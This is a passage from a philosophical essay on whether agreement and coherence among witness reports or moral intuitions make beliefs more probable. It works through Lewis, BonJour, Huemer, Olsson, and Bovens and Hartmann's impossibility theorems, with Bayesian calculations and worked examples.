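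Olsson replies that BonJour's theory depends on not requiring reports to be individually credible, since that is what distinguishes it from Lewis's. If we don't know at first whether the witnesses are reliable, and they could have named more than two people, then each report already has some credibility before we compare it with the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests it may be more charitable not to attribute such an unusual definition of credibility to BonJour.

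Roche has a better argument that doesn't depend on what BonJour meant. Coherentists deny that any belief is *justified* without support from other beliefs, but they can accept that an unsupported belief is a sign of the truth. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, who is clairvoyant but doesn't know it. Norman believes that the President is in New York but has no reason to. A coherentist will say that his belief is unjustified. But if his clairvoyance is reliable, his believing it makes it much more probable that the President is there. Coherentists could therefore accept the proof and hold that coherence turns beliefs that are merely signs of the truth into justified ones.

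This may save coherentism as a theory of justification, but it concedes the point that matters to the realist. On Roche's view, coherence can make beliefs more likely to be true when the individual beliefs have likelihood ratios above 1, and Lewis could agree with that.

### Weaker kinds of independence

Another way to resist the proof is to reject Conditional Independence. Lewis himself used a weaker condition. He required that one report not make another more probable *supposing that the story is false*, but required nothing similar for the case where it is true. Ironically, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this weaker condition allows individually worthless reports to become valuable together.

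A rather artificial example shows how. Suppose two witnesses decide what to say by tossing coins, and accuse Smith on heads. They toss separate coins if Smith is innocent, but share a single toss if he is guilty. Each witness accuses Smith half the time whether or not he is guilty, so an accusation from one of them is no evidence. But *both* accuse him half the time if he is guilty and only a quarter of the time if he is innocent. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.18.

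Olsson concludes that Lewis's condition is too weak, which seems right. The witnesses in the example are not independent if Smith is guilty, because both follow the same coin. They therefore lack the kind of independence that made Lewis's original story persuasive.

Huemer, however, came to think that coherentists could accept cases like this, and that his own refutation of them had failed. He explains why in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 paper of that name. The purpose of the independence condition was to exclude witnesses who copy each other, and a weaker condition is enough for that:

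$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) > P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A)$$

This requires only that, once the first witness has accused Smith, the second is more likely to agree if Smith is guilty than if he is innocent. The coin-tossers meet this requirement, but a witness who purely copies the first does not. Together with Nonfoundationalism, the requirement implies Coherence Justification.

Huemer then found that it also implies something no coherentist wants. If both coin-tossers *fail* to accuse Smith, their joint silence is evidence against him, because it too is twice as likely if he is guilty. Huemer calls this negative coherence justification, and it generalizes beyond this example. If the first accusation is worthless on average but raises the probability of guilt when the second witness also accuses Smith, it must lower that probability when the second witness is silent. The second witness's silence is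 also worthless on average. Since it lowers the probability of guilt when the first witness accuses Smith, it must raise that probability when the first witness is silent too.

To avoid this, Huemer replaced Nonfoundationalism as well. His new condition is that an accusation is worthless if the other witness does not back it up:

$$P(A \mid E_1, \neg E_2) = P(A \mid E_2, \neg E_1) = P(A)$$

The revised conditions are consistent with Coherence Justification, and they no longer imply that silence is evidence of guilt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics could call the defence incomplete because Huemer has not shown that Coherence Justification *follows* from these conditions.

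It does follow. The new independence condition implies that Smith is more likely to be guilty if the second witness agrees with the first than if he doesn't. The other condition sets the probability of Smith's guilt at 0.1 if the second witness doesn't agree, so it must be above 0.1 if he does.

But this also gives each accusation some credibility of its own. When we have heard only the first witness, the probability of Smith's guilt is a weighted average of what it will be if the second concurs and what it will be if he doesn't. It will be above 0.1 if he concurs and 0.1 if he doesn't, so the average is above 0.1. Two ordinary witnesses can meet Huemer's conditions. Suppose each independently accuses Smith with probability 0.8 if he is guilty and 0.2 if he is innocent. If only one accuses him, the accusation and the silence cancel out, and the probability is 0.1 again. But such a witness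 is not worthless, since his accusation raises the probability to 0.31 before we hear from the other.

Huemer has therefore shown that coherentists don't have to accept the conditions of his original proof. But he hasn't shown that agreement between independent witnesses can create credibility where there was none, at least in the sense Lewis had in mind. He says he still doesn't find coherentism plausible.

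Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, argues that the proof does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Suppose that two witnesses, each nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth, both accuse Smith and say the culprit wore a green hat. Each report on its own is worthless as evidence of Smith's guilt. But the hat could have been any of ten colours, and liars make up the colour at random, so two liars would match only one time in ten, while two truth-tellers would always match. The agreement therefore raises the probability of guilt from 0.1 to about 0.53.

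In this way, worthless evidence for a claim can become good evidence for it. This also explains why matching details impress juries. But each report was already some evidence for the witness's whole statement, because a single report raises the probability that Smith did it in a green hat from a prior of 0.01 to 0.1. Agreement about the hat therefore increases credibility that each report as a whole already had.

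### Poston's snake

Lewis and BonJour both thought that agreement works by making us more confident that the witnesses are reliable. The proof leaves this out, so Olsson built a model that includes it. In the model, either both witnesses are perfectly reliable or both pick a suspect at random. If *r* is the probability that they are reliable, the probability that Smith is guilty after one accusation is

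$$P(A \mid E_1) = r + (1 - r)\,P(A)$$

This is higher than *P*(*A*) unless *r* is zero or Smith's guilt was already certain. A single accusation is therefore uninformative only to someone certain that the witnesses are guessing, and such a person will learn nothing from their agreement either. If *r* is 1%, one accusation raises the probability of guilt from 10% to only 10.9%, but if we extend the model to more witnesses, two accusations raise it to 18%, three to 55% and four to 92%.

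Poston accepts the mathematics but denies that reports must be credible before anyone notices that they cohere. One night he saw an odd shadow in his toddler's bedroom and dismissed it. A day later the toddler said something like "snake", and Poston took it for a game. A few days after that, his six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake" while the children were playing. He had not suspected a snake until then, but now the three events fitted together, so he emptied the room and found one.

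On Poston's account, each report was worthless to him until he saw that they were coherent, which led him to treat them all as evidence. He argues that the proof wrongly assumes a report's value stays the same throughout. He compares the change to tossing an ordinary coin you assume is fair. If it comes up heads 723 times out of 1,000, you should change your mind, but if you had given its fairness a probability of 1, Bayes's theorem would never let you. Poston suggests that noticing coherence can similarly make it rational to replace your old probabilities instead of merely updating them.

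Poston is probably right that someone may not know her evidence is worth anything until she sees how well it fits together. But it doesn't follow that the fit made it worth something. Toddlers are surely a little more likely to say "snake" when there is a snake in the room, even if their parents reasonably ignore them. Poston notes that critics have made a similar point, and replies that a rational person is not *required* to be moved by such weak evidence. Perhaps not, but if the children's chatter had had nothing to do with snakes, the search would have been a waste of time however well the three events fitted together. The coin example also seems to show that nobody should have been completely certain that the coin was fair. Anyone with a slight doubt could have treated each head as very weak evidence of bias.

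Poston also offers a model that doesn't replace old probabilities. He adds a separate claim, *C*, that the evidence is coherent, and requires each report to be worthless only when *C* is false. He finds probabilities that meet both this requirement and Conditional Independence and make coherent reports support the reported claim. But he admits that these conditions don't guarantee support, since other probabilities meet them and make coherent reports count *against* the reported claim.

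In *Explanatory Coherence and the Impossibility of Confirmation by Coherence* (2021), Poston considers a more radical reply, which draws on the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence. In that theory, coherence depends on which claims explain or contradict one another, and these relations aren't defined in terms of probability. Poston argues that the failure of BonJour's view is an artefact of the probabilistic framework, and that Thagard's theory avoids this failure.

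This is reasonable for a coherentist to say if she wants to know which beliefs to accept. It is less useful for deciding whether coherence makes beliefs more *likely* to be true, which is a question about probability. If a theory recommends accepting a coherent set of beliefs that is no more probable than before, it lacks the connection with truth that the realist wanted. Thagard's theory also isn't a clear case of creating credibility from nothing, since one of his principles gives claims that describe observations some acceptability of their own.

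### What weak foundationalists gain

The result supports weak foundationalism, since it allows coherence to increase the credibility that reports already have, but not to create credibility from nothing, as BonJour wanted it to. Suppose each report has some credibility, so that *P*(*A* | *E*₁) and *P*(*A* | *E*₂) are both higher than *P*(*A*). If Conditional Independence also holds, the two reports together always support *A* more strongly than either does alone.

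Weak foundationalists need the independence condition too, because pieces of evidence that each support a claim can together count against it. If you expected almost nobody at a party, hearing that Ann came supports the claim that exactly one guest came. Hearing that Bob came also supports it, but if both came, the claim is false.

For the moral realist, the result also makes the isolation objection more precise. She can start with a weak connection between moral judgments and moral facts. It is enough if people are slightly more likely to have a given moral intuition when it is true than when it is false, and if their intuitions are independent enough. Whether moral intuitions meet these conditions is a further question.

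However, Olsson argues that Lewis expected too much even from weak foundationalism. Lewis thought we can't say how credible our memories are to begin with, and don't need to, as long as they have *some* credibility. But ten independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 2 raise a probability of 0.1 to 0.99, while ten with a likelihood ratio of 1.01 raise it only to 0.11. We would need nearly 700 reports that weak to reach 0.99.

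Lewis acknowledged that less credible memories would have to agree more extensively, but treated this as unimportant. Olsson replies that if we don't know how credible our memories are, we can't tell whether they agree extensively enough. A realist who claims only that moral intuitions have some initial credibility has the same problem.

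## Is a more coherent set of beliefs always more probable?

Suppose a moral realist can show that each moral intuition is some evidence and that people's intuitions are reasonably independent of one another. Agreement between them would then also be evidence, which it couldn't be if each intuition were worthless. She might now hope that whenever two moral outlooks rest on equally good intuitions, the more coherent one is more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued in 2003 that no measure of coherence makes this rule hold in every case, and Erik Olsson gave a different proof in 2005. Philosophers call these results impossibility theorems. Both need only a little algebra, but they depend on what a measure of coherence is and on which probability is being compared.

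### Putting a number on coherence

C. I. Lewis counted a set of statements as coherent if each is more probable given the rest. Olsson gives a counterexample. Suppose that all and only students like parties, that all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and that very few students are in their eighties. Detectives hear that a murder suspect is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds. Each of these statements is certain given the other three, so the set is coherent by Lewis's definition. But the first two statements fit very poorly with the last two. Lewis's definition is also all-or-nothing, so it can't rank one coherent set above another.

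The simplest numerical measure, the prior probability that all the statements are true, also fails. Suppose two witnesses to a robbery both say that Steve did it. Of two others, one says it was Steve, Martin or David, and the other says it was Steve, John or James. Both statements in each pair are true exactly when Steve did it, so the two pairs have the same joint probability, even though only the first two witnesses agree completely.

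Two better measures divide the joint probability by something. Olsson suggested one of them in 2002 without endorsing it, and David Glass proposed it independently in the same year:

$$C_{GO}(A_1,\dots,A_n)=\frac{P(A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)}{P(A_1\vee\dots\vee A_n)}$$

This is the probability that all the claims are true, given that at least one of them is. It runs from 0, when they can't all be true, to 1, when they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Tomoji Shogenji had proposed the other in 1999:

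$$C_{S}(A_1,\dots,A_n)=\frac{P(A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)}{P(A_1)\times\dots\times P(A_n)}$$

This is how many times more probable it is that all the claims are true than if they were unrelated. Unrelated claims score 1, and there is no upper limit.

If there are ten equally likely suspects, two witness statements that both name Steve have a Glass-Olsson score of 1 and a Shogenji score of 10. If both statements instead say that it was Steve, Martin or David, the Glass-Olsson score is still 1, but the Shogenji score is only 3.3. Olsson (2005) explains in *The Impossibility of Coherence* that the Glass-Olsson measure captures how well claims agree, while Shogenji's captures how striking their agreement is.

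The two measures can also rank the same sets in opposite orders. Bovens and Hartmann imagine a search for a body in Tokyo, on a map of 100 squares that are equally likely to contain it. In one version, one witness says the body is in squares 41 to 60 and another says it is in squares 51 to 70. In the other version, the witnesses are vaguer and say squares 26 to 60 and squares 41 to 75.

| | Narrow reports | Broad reports |
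|---|---|---|
| Probability that both are true | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shogenji | 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.20) = 2.5 | 0.20 / (0.35 × 0.35) = 1.6 |
| Glass-Olsson | 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 |

The broad reports overlap more in proportion to their size, but their overlap is less surprising. Bovens and Hartmann think there is no right answer about which pair is more coherent. *Coherence and the Role of Specificity* (Bovens and Hartmann 2005) gives a more extreme example, in which one pair of witnesses name ten squares each and share only one, and another pair name eighty each and share sixty-four. The claims in each pair are probabilistically independent, so both pairs score 1 on Shogenji's measure, but they score 0.05 and 0.67 on the Glass-Olsson measure.

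Moral agreement varies in the same way. Nearly everyone agrees that fairness matters, but they were never likely to disagree. It would be more impressive if people who had never met arrived at the same detailed view about when it is fair to tax inheritances.

The impossibility theorems apply to all of these measures, so we don't need to decide which is best. Olsson defines a coherence measure as any number calculated from the probabilities of the claims and their logical combinations. The calculation can't use the reliability of whoever made the claims, and both theorems rely on this restriction. It is a reasonable restriction, because how well two statements fit together doesn't depend on who made them.

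### The detective and the penguin

In 1994, before anyone had proposed these two measures, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making beliefs more coherent often makes them less likely to be true. In their example, as Olsson recounts it, a detective has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, since he had a motive and several credible witnesses say they saw him do it. But another credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, and that this witness mistook the twin for him. The detective's beliefs now fit together much better, but she has added a belief that the earlier ones didn't imply, so there are more ways for the set to contain a mistake.

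If this argument works, it is a serious problem for moral theorists. The woman who broke a promise in order to drive her neighbour to hospital explained several of her judgments with the principle that an emergency can justify breaking a promise. All those judgments could be right and the principle still be wrong. By Klein and Warfield's reasoning, adopting the principle therefore made her moral beliefs less likely to be jointly true, and the same goes for anyone who adopts a general moral principle that their judgments don't already imply.

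Bovens and Olsson replied that Klein and Warfield had used the wrong probability. They had compared how probable the two lists of claims would be if nobody had reported or believed any of them. What matters is how probable the claims are *given* that someone has. Olsson states the difference as two definitions of truth-conduciveness. A measure *C* is *propositionally* truth-conducive if, whenever

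$$C(A_1,\dots,A_n) > C(B_1,\dots,B_m),$$

it is also true that

$$P(A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n) > P(B_1\wedge\dots\wedge B_m).$$

It is *doxastically* truth-conducive (from the Greek for belief) if, whenever the same condition holds,

$$P(A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n \mid \mathrm{Bel}A_1,\dots,\mathrm{Bel}A_n) > P(B_1\wedge\dots\wedge B_m \mid \mathrm{Bel}B_1,\dots,\mathrm{Bel}B_m),$$

where Bel*A* means that a certain person believes *A*. One can put other kinds of report in place of the beliefs.

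The propositional definition seems to address the wrong question, because it applies to any list of claims, while people who defend coherence as a guide to truth are interested only in claims that someone has made. The only measure discussed so far that satisfies the definition is the prior joint probability, which does so trivially and isn't a plausible measure of coherence.

If believing something means being certain of it, the probabilities in the doxastic definition can't be the believer's own, because she would give all her beliefs a probability of 1. They could instead be those of someone else assessing her beliefs. Alternatively, the reports could be something weaker than beliefs, such as memories or moral intuitions. People can have a strong sense that an act was wrong without being certain that it was.

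A case from Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* shows how much the reports matter. Independent sources tell us that someone's pet, Tweety, is a bird and that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly, since almost all pet birds can fly. Then another source tells us that Tweety is a penguin, and all three claims fit together well.

For example, suppose that among every 1,000 pets there are 490 birds that can fly, 490 animals such as cats and dogs that aren't birds and can't fly, ten bats, and ten flightless birds (eight penguins and two emus). The prior probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 10 in 1,000, and the prior probability that Tweety is a flightless bird *and* a penguin is 8 in 1,000. As Klein and Warfield would expect, the more coherent story has the lower prior.

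Now suppose that each source is ten times as likely to make its claim if it is true as if it is false. Each false claim in the story then makes the reports ten times less likely. After the first two reports, the ten flightless birds still count in full, the 980 pets that fit only one report count for a tenth as much, and the ten bats count for a hundredth. The probability that both reports are true is therefore

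$$\frac{10}{10+98+0.1}\approx 9\%.$$

When the third source says that Tweety is a penguin, the eight penguins count in full. The emus, which fit two reports out of three, count for a tenth, the flying birds and the cats and dogs for a hundredth, and the bats for a thousandth. The probability that all three reports are true is

$$\frac{8}{8+0.2+9.8+0.01}\approx 44\%.$$

So the longer story is much more likely to be true than the shorter one was, even though its prior probability is lower. Klein and Warfield are right about priors, but it doesn't follow that the detective's beliefs became less likely to be true when she learned about the twin, because she gained new evidence as well as a new belief.

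This reply is less helpful to moral theorists than it looks. Suppose that no third source exists, and we guess that Tweety is a penguin because that would explain the two reports. The probability that Tweety is a flightless bird stays at 9%, and the probability that Tweety is also a penguin is 7%. Klein and Warfield are right about this case, because we have added a belief without adding any evidence. If the woman with the broken promise accepts her principle only because it explains her judgments, she has done the same. She may have good reasons to accept it, and it may help her with new cases, but her new set of beliefs can't be more likely to be *jointly* true than the old set was unless the principle has some evidence of its own, for instance if it also strikes her as true when she considers it in the abstract.

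### What has to stay equal

Everyone in the debate compares sets of reports that are equally reliable and equally independent. They disagree about whether the reported claims must also start with the same joint probability.

Bovens and Olsson originally thought that a more coherent set of beliefs is always more probable. They imagined two witnesses who independently say that a dog died of witchcraft, and two others, one of whom says it died of cancer and the other of pneumonia. The witchcraft reports agree perfectly, while the other two are merely compatible. But the dog is still more likely to have died of both diseases than of witchcraft. This seems to be due to the initial improbability of witchcraft rather than to coherence.

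Olsson later changed his mind. He thinks "other things being equal" should cover only factors that can vary without restricting how coherent the claims are. Reliability is such a factor, because we can imagine the same two statements coming from better or worse witnesses, but the prior probability often isn't. On Shogenji's measure, for example, if two witnesses name the same one of ten suspects, their statements have a coherence score of 10 because the prior is 1/10, so the score can't change while the prior stays the same.

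For a similar reason, Olsson thinks that the two sets being compared needn't contain the same *number* of reports, and this is a problem for the Glass-Olsson measure. Suppose two people say that a die landed on one. Another time, ninety-nine out of a hundred people say that it landed on one, and the last says that it landed on one or two. The two people score 1 because they agree perfectly, while the hundred score only 0.5 even though they are obviously more convincing.

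There is something to be said for both positions on priors. But it is possible to prove an impossibility theorem on either of them.

### Bovens and Hartmann's theorem

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, hold both the reliability of the sources and the joint prior fixed. They consider *n* sources, each of which reports a different claim. Every source has the same probability *p* of reporting its claim if the claim is true, and the same lower probability *q* of reporting it if it is false. Each report depends only on the claim it is about. They write

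$$x = \frac{q}{p}$$

so *x* is the likelihood ratio of a report turned upside down. An *x* close to 0 means that the sources are excellent, and an *x* close to 1 means that they are nearly worthless.

Let *a*₀ be the prior probability that none of the claims is false, *a*₁ the prior probability that exactly one is false, and so on up to *aₙ*, the prior probability that they are all false. The probability that all the claims are true, given the reports, follows in four steps:

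1. If exactly *i* claims are false, then *i* sources have made false reports and *n* − *i* have made true ones. Because the sources are independent, the probability of getting all these reports is *p*ⁿ⁻ⁱ*q*ⁱ, whichever claims are the false ones.
2. The overall probability of getting the reports is therefore the sum of *aᵢp*ⁿ⁻ⁱ*q*ⁱ over every *i* from 0 to *n*.
3. By Bayes's theorem, the posterior probability that all the claims are true is the part of this sum in which none of them is false, *a*₀*p*ⁿ, divided by the whole sum.
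4. Dividing the top and bottom by *p*ⁿ gives

$$P^*=\frac{a_0}{a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+\dots+a_nx^n}$$

The calculation about Tweety was an instance of this formula with *x* = 0.1.

Bovens and Hartmann then compare two sets of three claims. In the first set, the probabilities that none, one, two and three of the claims are false are 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.55, respectively. In the second, they are 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, reports that Bovens and Hartmann used the same numbers in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*.

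To picture these numbers, suppose three witnesses each name an area on the map of Tokyo. In the *clustered* case, all three name the same five squares, exactly two name each of another 30, only one names each of another 10, and nobody names the remaining 55. In the *scattered* case, all three name the same five squares, exactly two name each of another 20, only one names each of another 70, and nobody names the remaining five. The clustered reports seem more coherent because the witnesses are mostly pointing to the same part of the city. If the three witnesses name areas of about the same size, the clustered reports also score higher on both measures, with a Shogenji score of 2.2 compared with 0.69 for the scattered reports, and a Glass-Olsson score of 0.11 compared with 0.05.

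The prior probability that all three reports are true is 5% in both cases. The table shows how much each possibility contributes to the bottom of the fraction, for good witnesses (*x* = 0.1) and for rather poor ones (*x* = 0.5).

| | Clustered, *x* = 0.1 | Scattered, *x* = 0.1 | Clustered, *x* = 0.5 | Scattered, *x* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None false | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| One false | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
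| Two false | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Three false | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.069 | 0.006 |
| **Posterior** | **0.613** | **0.649** | **0.170** | **0.151** |

If the witnesses are poor, the clustered reports are more likely to be jointly true, as we would expect, but if the witnesses are good, the scattered reports are more likely to be. The order reverses at *x* = 0.2, where the witnesses are five times as likely to make a report if it is true as if it is false.

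The reason is that good witnesses seldom make mistakes, so two or three of them are unlikely to be wrong at once. The only serious alternative to all three being right is that exactly one is wrong, and that was more probable beforehand in the clustered case (0.30 against 0.20). With poor witnesses, two mistakes are less unlikely, so the 70 squares in which two of the three would be wrong lower the probability that all three are right in the scattered case.

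This is a problem for every measure of coherence, not just the two above. A measure has to depend only on the probabilities of the claims, and these stay the same however good the witnesses are. So any measure ranks the two cases in the same order for good witnesses as for poor ones. If it ranks the clustered reports as more coherent, the more coherent set is less likely to be true when the witnesses are good, and if it ranks the scattered reports as more coherent, the more coherent set is less likely to be true when the witnesses are poor.

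The numbers aren't a freak. Bovens and Hartmann give a recipe for producing similar cases with any number of claims above three. Choose some number *k* of false claims, between 2 and *n* − 2, that has a prior probability above zero. Take a small amount of probability, 3*d*, away from the possibility that exactly *k* claims are false. Give *d* of it to the possibility that *k* − 1 are false and 2*d* to the possibility that *k* + 1 are. The joint prior doesn't change, but the bottom of the fraction changes by

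$$d\,x^{k-1}(1-x)(1-2x)$$

which is positive when *x* is below 0.5 and negative when it is above. The new set is therefore less probable than the old one if the sources are good and more probable if they are poor.

With only two claims, however, fixing the joint prior makes the problem disappear. The formula is then

$$P^*=\frac{a_0}{a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2}$$

and since *x*² is smaller than *x*, the posterior always goes up if we reduce the probability that exactly one claim is false and increase the probability that both are. The Glass-Olsson score goes up too, so that measure is truth-conducive for pairs of claims with equal priors and equally good sources. This fits the example of the two genetic tests that point to narrow or broad regions with the same overlap. The scientist is right to be more confident when the regions nearly coincide, however good the tests are.

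Shogenji's measure doesn't always behave like this for pairs, although Bovens and Hartmann say that all existing measures do. Suppose one witness names ten squares and the other names the same ten and twenty more. Their Shogenji score is 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.30), or 3.3. Two witnesses who name nineteen squares each, with ten in common, score only 2.8. But the second pair's reports are slightly more likely to be both true, because only 18 squares would make exactly one witness wrong, compared with 20 for the first pair.

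Olsson thinks that Bovens and Hartmann proved less than they claimed. If a measure gives the clustered and scattered reports the same score, neither set is more coherent, so the rule that more coherent sets are more probable doesn't apply to them. But this objection fails against the rule that Bovens and Hartmann had in mind, as Schupbach states it. In his version, a set that is no less coherent must be no less probable, so two sets with the same score must be equally probable whatever *x* is, and these aren't.

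Olsson is right that the weaker rule survives, but using ties to save it has a serious drawback. Suppose the clustered case changes slightly, so that 28 squares instead of 30 are named by exactly two witnesses, and 57 instead of 55 are named by none. The witnesses now agree slightly better, and their reports are slightly more likely to be jointly true for every value of *x* between 0 and 1. But the improved reports and the scattered ones still switch order in probability at about *x* = 0.15, so a measure that avoids the problem by ties has to give these two the same score as well. It then gives the improved reports the same score as the original clustered ones, and misses a difference in coherence that does go with a difference in probability.

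Bovens and Hartmann would give up the assumption that we can always say whether one set of beliefs is more coherent than another, less coherent, or equally coherent. They think this is the weakest of the assumptions that lead to the contradiction, and that people often can't make such comparisons.

### Olsson's theorem

In Bovens and Hartmann's theorem, we know from the start how reliable the witnesses are. Lewis was interested in witnesses and memories whose reliability we *don't* know, and which we come to trust more when they agree. Olsson's theorem is about a simple case of this kind, with only two witnesses who say exactly the same thing.

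Let *h* be the prior probability of the claim both witnesses make, and *r* the probability that a given witness is reliable. A reliable witness makes the claim only if it is true, and always makes it then. An unreliable witness makes the claim with probability *h* whether or not it is true. If there are ten equally likely suspects, he accuses Smith one time in ten. In the Olsson model that allowed for uncertain reliability and supported Lewis against BonJour, the witnesses were either both reliable or both unreliable. Here one can be reliable and the other not.

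The posterior probability of the claim follows from Bayes's theorem:

1. If the claim is true, a witness makes it if he is reliable, or if he is unreliable and happens to say it. The probability of this is *r* + (1 − *r*)*h*.
2. If the claim is false, he makes it only if he is unreliable and happens to say it, which has probability (1 − *r*)*h*.
3. The witnesses are independent, so the probability that both of them make the claim is the square of the first figure if it is true, and the square of the second if it is false.
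4. Putting these into Bayes's theorem and simplifying gives

$$P(H\mid E_1,E_2)=\frac{\bigl(h+r(1-h)\bigr)^2}{h+r^2(1-h)}$$

Here are some values of this posterior probability for witnesses who have a 20% or a 50% chance of being reliable.

| Prior probability of the claim (*h*) | Posterior if *r* = 0.2 | Posterior if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
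| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

It may seem odd that a claim with a prior of 1% can end up more probable than one with a prior of 50%. But a low prior has two effects. It makes the claim harder to believe, and it also makes it harder to believe that two witnesses would have hit on the same claim by chance. If the prior is low enough, the second effect wins. As the prior rises from 0 to 1, the posterior falls at first and then rises again, and it is lowest when

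$$h=\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

The low point is at 0.17 if *r* is 0.2 and at 0.33 if *r* is 0.5. It moves because agreement is impressive only if the witnesses have a decent chance of being reliable. If they are almost certainly guessing, even a surprising agreement is probably luck.

Two witnesses might both say that Smith did it (a prior of 0.1), or both say that the culprit is a woman (a prior of 0.5, if half the suspects are women). Given the testimony, the claim about Smith is more probable than the claim about a woman if *r* is 0.5 (0.93 against 0.90), but less probable if *r* is 0.2 (0.58 against 0.69). Shogenji's measure rates the agreement about Smith as more coherent in both cases, at 10 against 2, so it puts the two agreements in the wrong order when *r* is 0.2. A measure that rated the agreement about a woman as more coherent would get the order wrong when *r* is 0.5.

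Olsson shows that changing *r* can reverse the order in this way for any two priors below 0.5. This rules out every measure that gives different scores to different cases of full agreement. When both witnesses make the same claim, a measure of coherence can depend only on the claim's prior, *h*. So suppose a measure gives different scores to two priors below 0.5.

- If the lower prior gets the higher score, choose an *r* so small that the low point of the curve comes before both priors. The posterior is then rising between them, so the claim with the lower score is more probable.
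- If the higher prior gets the higher score, choose an *r* so close to 1 that the low point comes after both priors. The posterior is then falling between them, so once again the claim with the lower score is more probable.

A truth-conducive measure must therefore give the same score to all priors below 0.5. It must also give that score to every prior of 0.5 or more. If it gave one of them a higher score, a claim with a tiny prior would have a lower score but a higher posterior, close to 1. If it gave one of them a lower score, we could choose a very small *r*, and the claim at the low point of the curve would have a higher score but a lower posterior, close to 0.

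So a measure can be truth-conducive in this situation only if it gives every case of full agreement between two witnesses the same score. Olsson calls such a measure *uninformative*, since its score stays the same even when the posterior varies from one case to another. This requirement rules out Shogenji's measure but not the Glass-Olsson measure, which gives all full agreement a score of 1. The Glass-Olsson measure fails on the clustered and scattered reports instead.

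The theorem also matters for moral agreement. Two people might agree that it is unjust to let children inherit large fortunes, or only that there is something unjust about how countries distribute wealth. The first agreement is more striking because it is more specific. Whether it is also more likely to be correct depends on how likely the two people are to be responding to moral facts, which nobody can learn from what they agree on.

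### How far the theorems reach

Olsson regards the two results as logically unrelated, which seems right. Bovens and Hartmann hold more things equal than he does, because they fix the joint prior as well as the reliability of the witnesses. Fixing the prior in Olsson's case would leave nothing to compare, since one pair of agreeing witnesses differs from another only in the prior probability of their claim. Someone who thinks the prior should stay equal therefore has no reason to worry about his theorem. But his proof shows that a truth-conducive measure must give the same score to every case of full agreement between two witnesses, whereas Bovens and Hartmann's proof concerns only certain pairs of sets. Schupbach objects that Bovens and Hartmann haven't justified their choice of what to hold equal, and shows that a different choice avoids their result.

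Both theorems are compatible with agreement being evidence. In every case above, the reports made the claims more probable, often much more. The good witnesses in the clustered case raised the probability of their joint story from 5% to 61%, and two witnesses with only a 20% chance of being reliable raised Smith's probability of guilt from 10% to 58%. The theorems are about whether *more* coherence always means a higher probability, and a rule that fails in some cases can still hold in most. Bovens and Hartmann's clustered reports became more probable at every level of reliability when the witnesses agreed a little better. Their theorem also allows for a partial ranking, which compares some sets of claims but not others.

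A moral realist can't tell from coherence alone whether a more coherent set of beliefs is more probable. A utilitarian's moral beliefs tend to be true or false together, so her outlook may be more coherent than that of someone who believes in a dozen separate duties. But to infer that the utilitarian's outlook is more likely to be wholly true, the realist may need to know roughly how reliable the intuitions behind both outlooks are. Many people turned to coherence because they had no independent way of finding this out.

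She might also ask why it matters whether an outlook is *wholly* true. Anyone with several hundred moral beliefs is almost certainly wrong about some of them, so she would do better to ask how many are likely to be true. Both theorems are about whether all of a person's beliefs are true together. Most philosophers in this debate have discussed the same thing, though Olsson mentions Trenton Merricks and Shogenji as exceptions. Shogenji concluded that truth-conduciveness is a matter of whether individual beliefs are true, and that coherence by itself has no bearing on this.

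Someone could become less likely to be right about everything and still be right more often. With good witnesses (*x* = 0.1), the scattered reports are more likely to be all true, but the clustered reports contain slightly more truths on average, 2.59 out of three against 2.56. The rule still fails if we compare the average number of truths, because with nearly worthless witnesses (*x* = 0.9) the scattered reports contain more, 1.29 against 0.96.

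## What link between coherence and truth survives the impossibility theorems?

A moral realist could accept the impossibility theorems and still treat coherence as a sign of truth that is right more often than not, much as a falling barometer is a useful sign of rain even though rain doesn't always follow. Or she could reject one of the theorems' assumptions and try to get the stronger rule back.

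### Coherence as a rule of thumb

Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, asked how useful coherence measures are for assigning probabilities when someone has only partial knowledge. He defined a *degree* of truth-conduciveness, so that a measure could do better or worse instead of just passing or failing, and used computer simulations to compare several measures. Schubert and Olsson (2012), in *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs*, sum up his result as showing that coherence makes truth more likely in most scenarios, though not all, so even Olsson accepts that there is evidence for a weaker link.

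But one of Angere's findings is awkward for coherentists. When very little knowledge was available, all the measures did about equally well, including the prior probability that all the claims are true, which isn't a plausible measure of coherence. Claims that are probable before anyone reports them tend to be probable afterwards too, which may account for some of the measures' success.

Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, avoid this problem by comparing only sets of claims with the same joint prior. They also propose a new measure, which divides the Glass-Olsson score by the score that the claims would have if they were unrelated but individually just as probable. This equals Shogenji's measure multiplied by a correction:

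$$C_{GO+}=C_S\times\frac{1-P(\neg A_1)\times\dots\times P(\neg A_n)}{1-P(\neg A_1\wedge\dots\wedge\neg A_n)}$$

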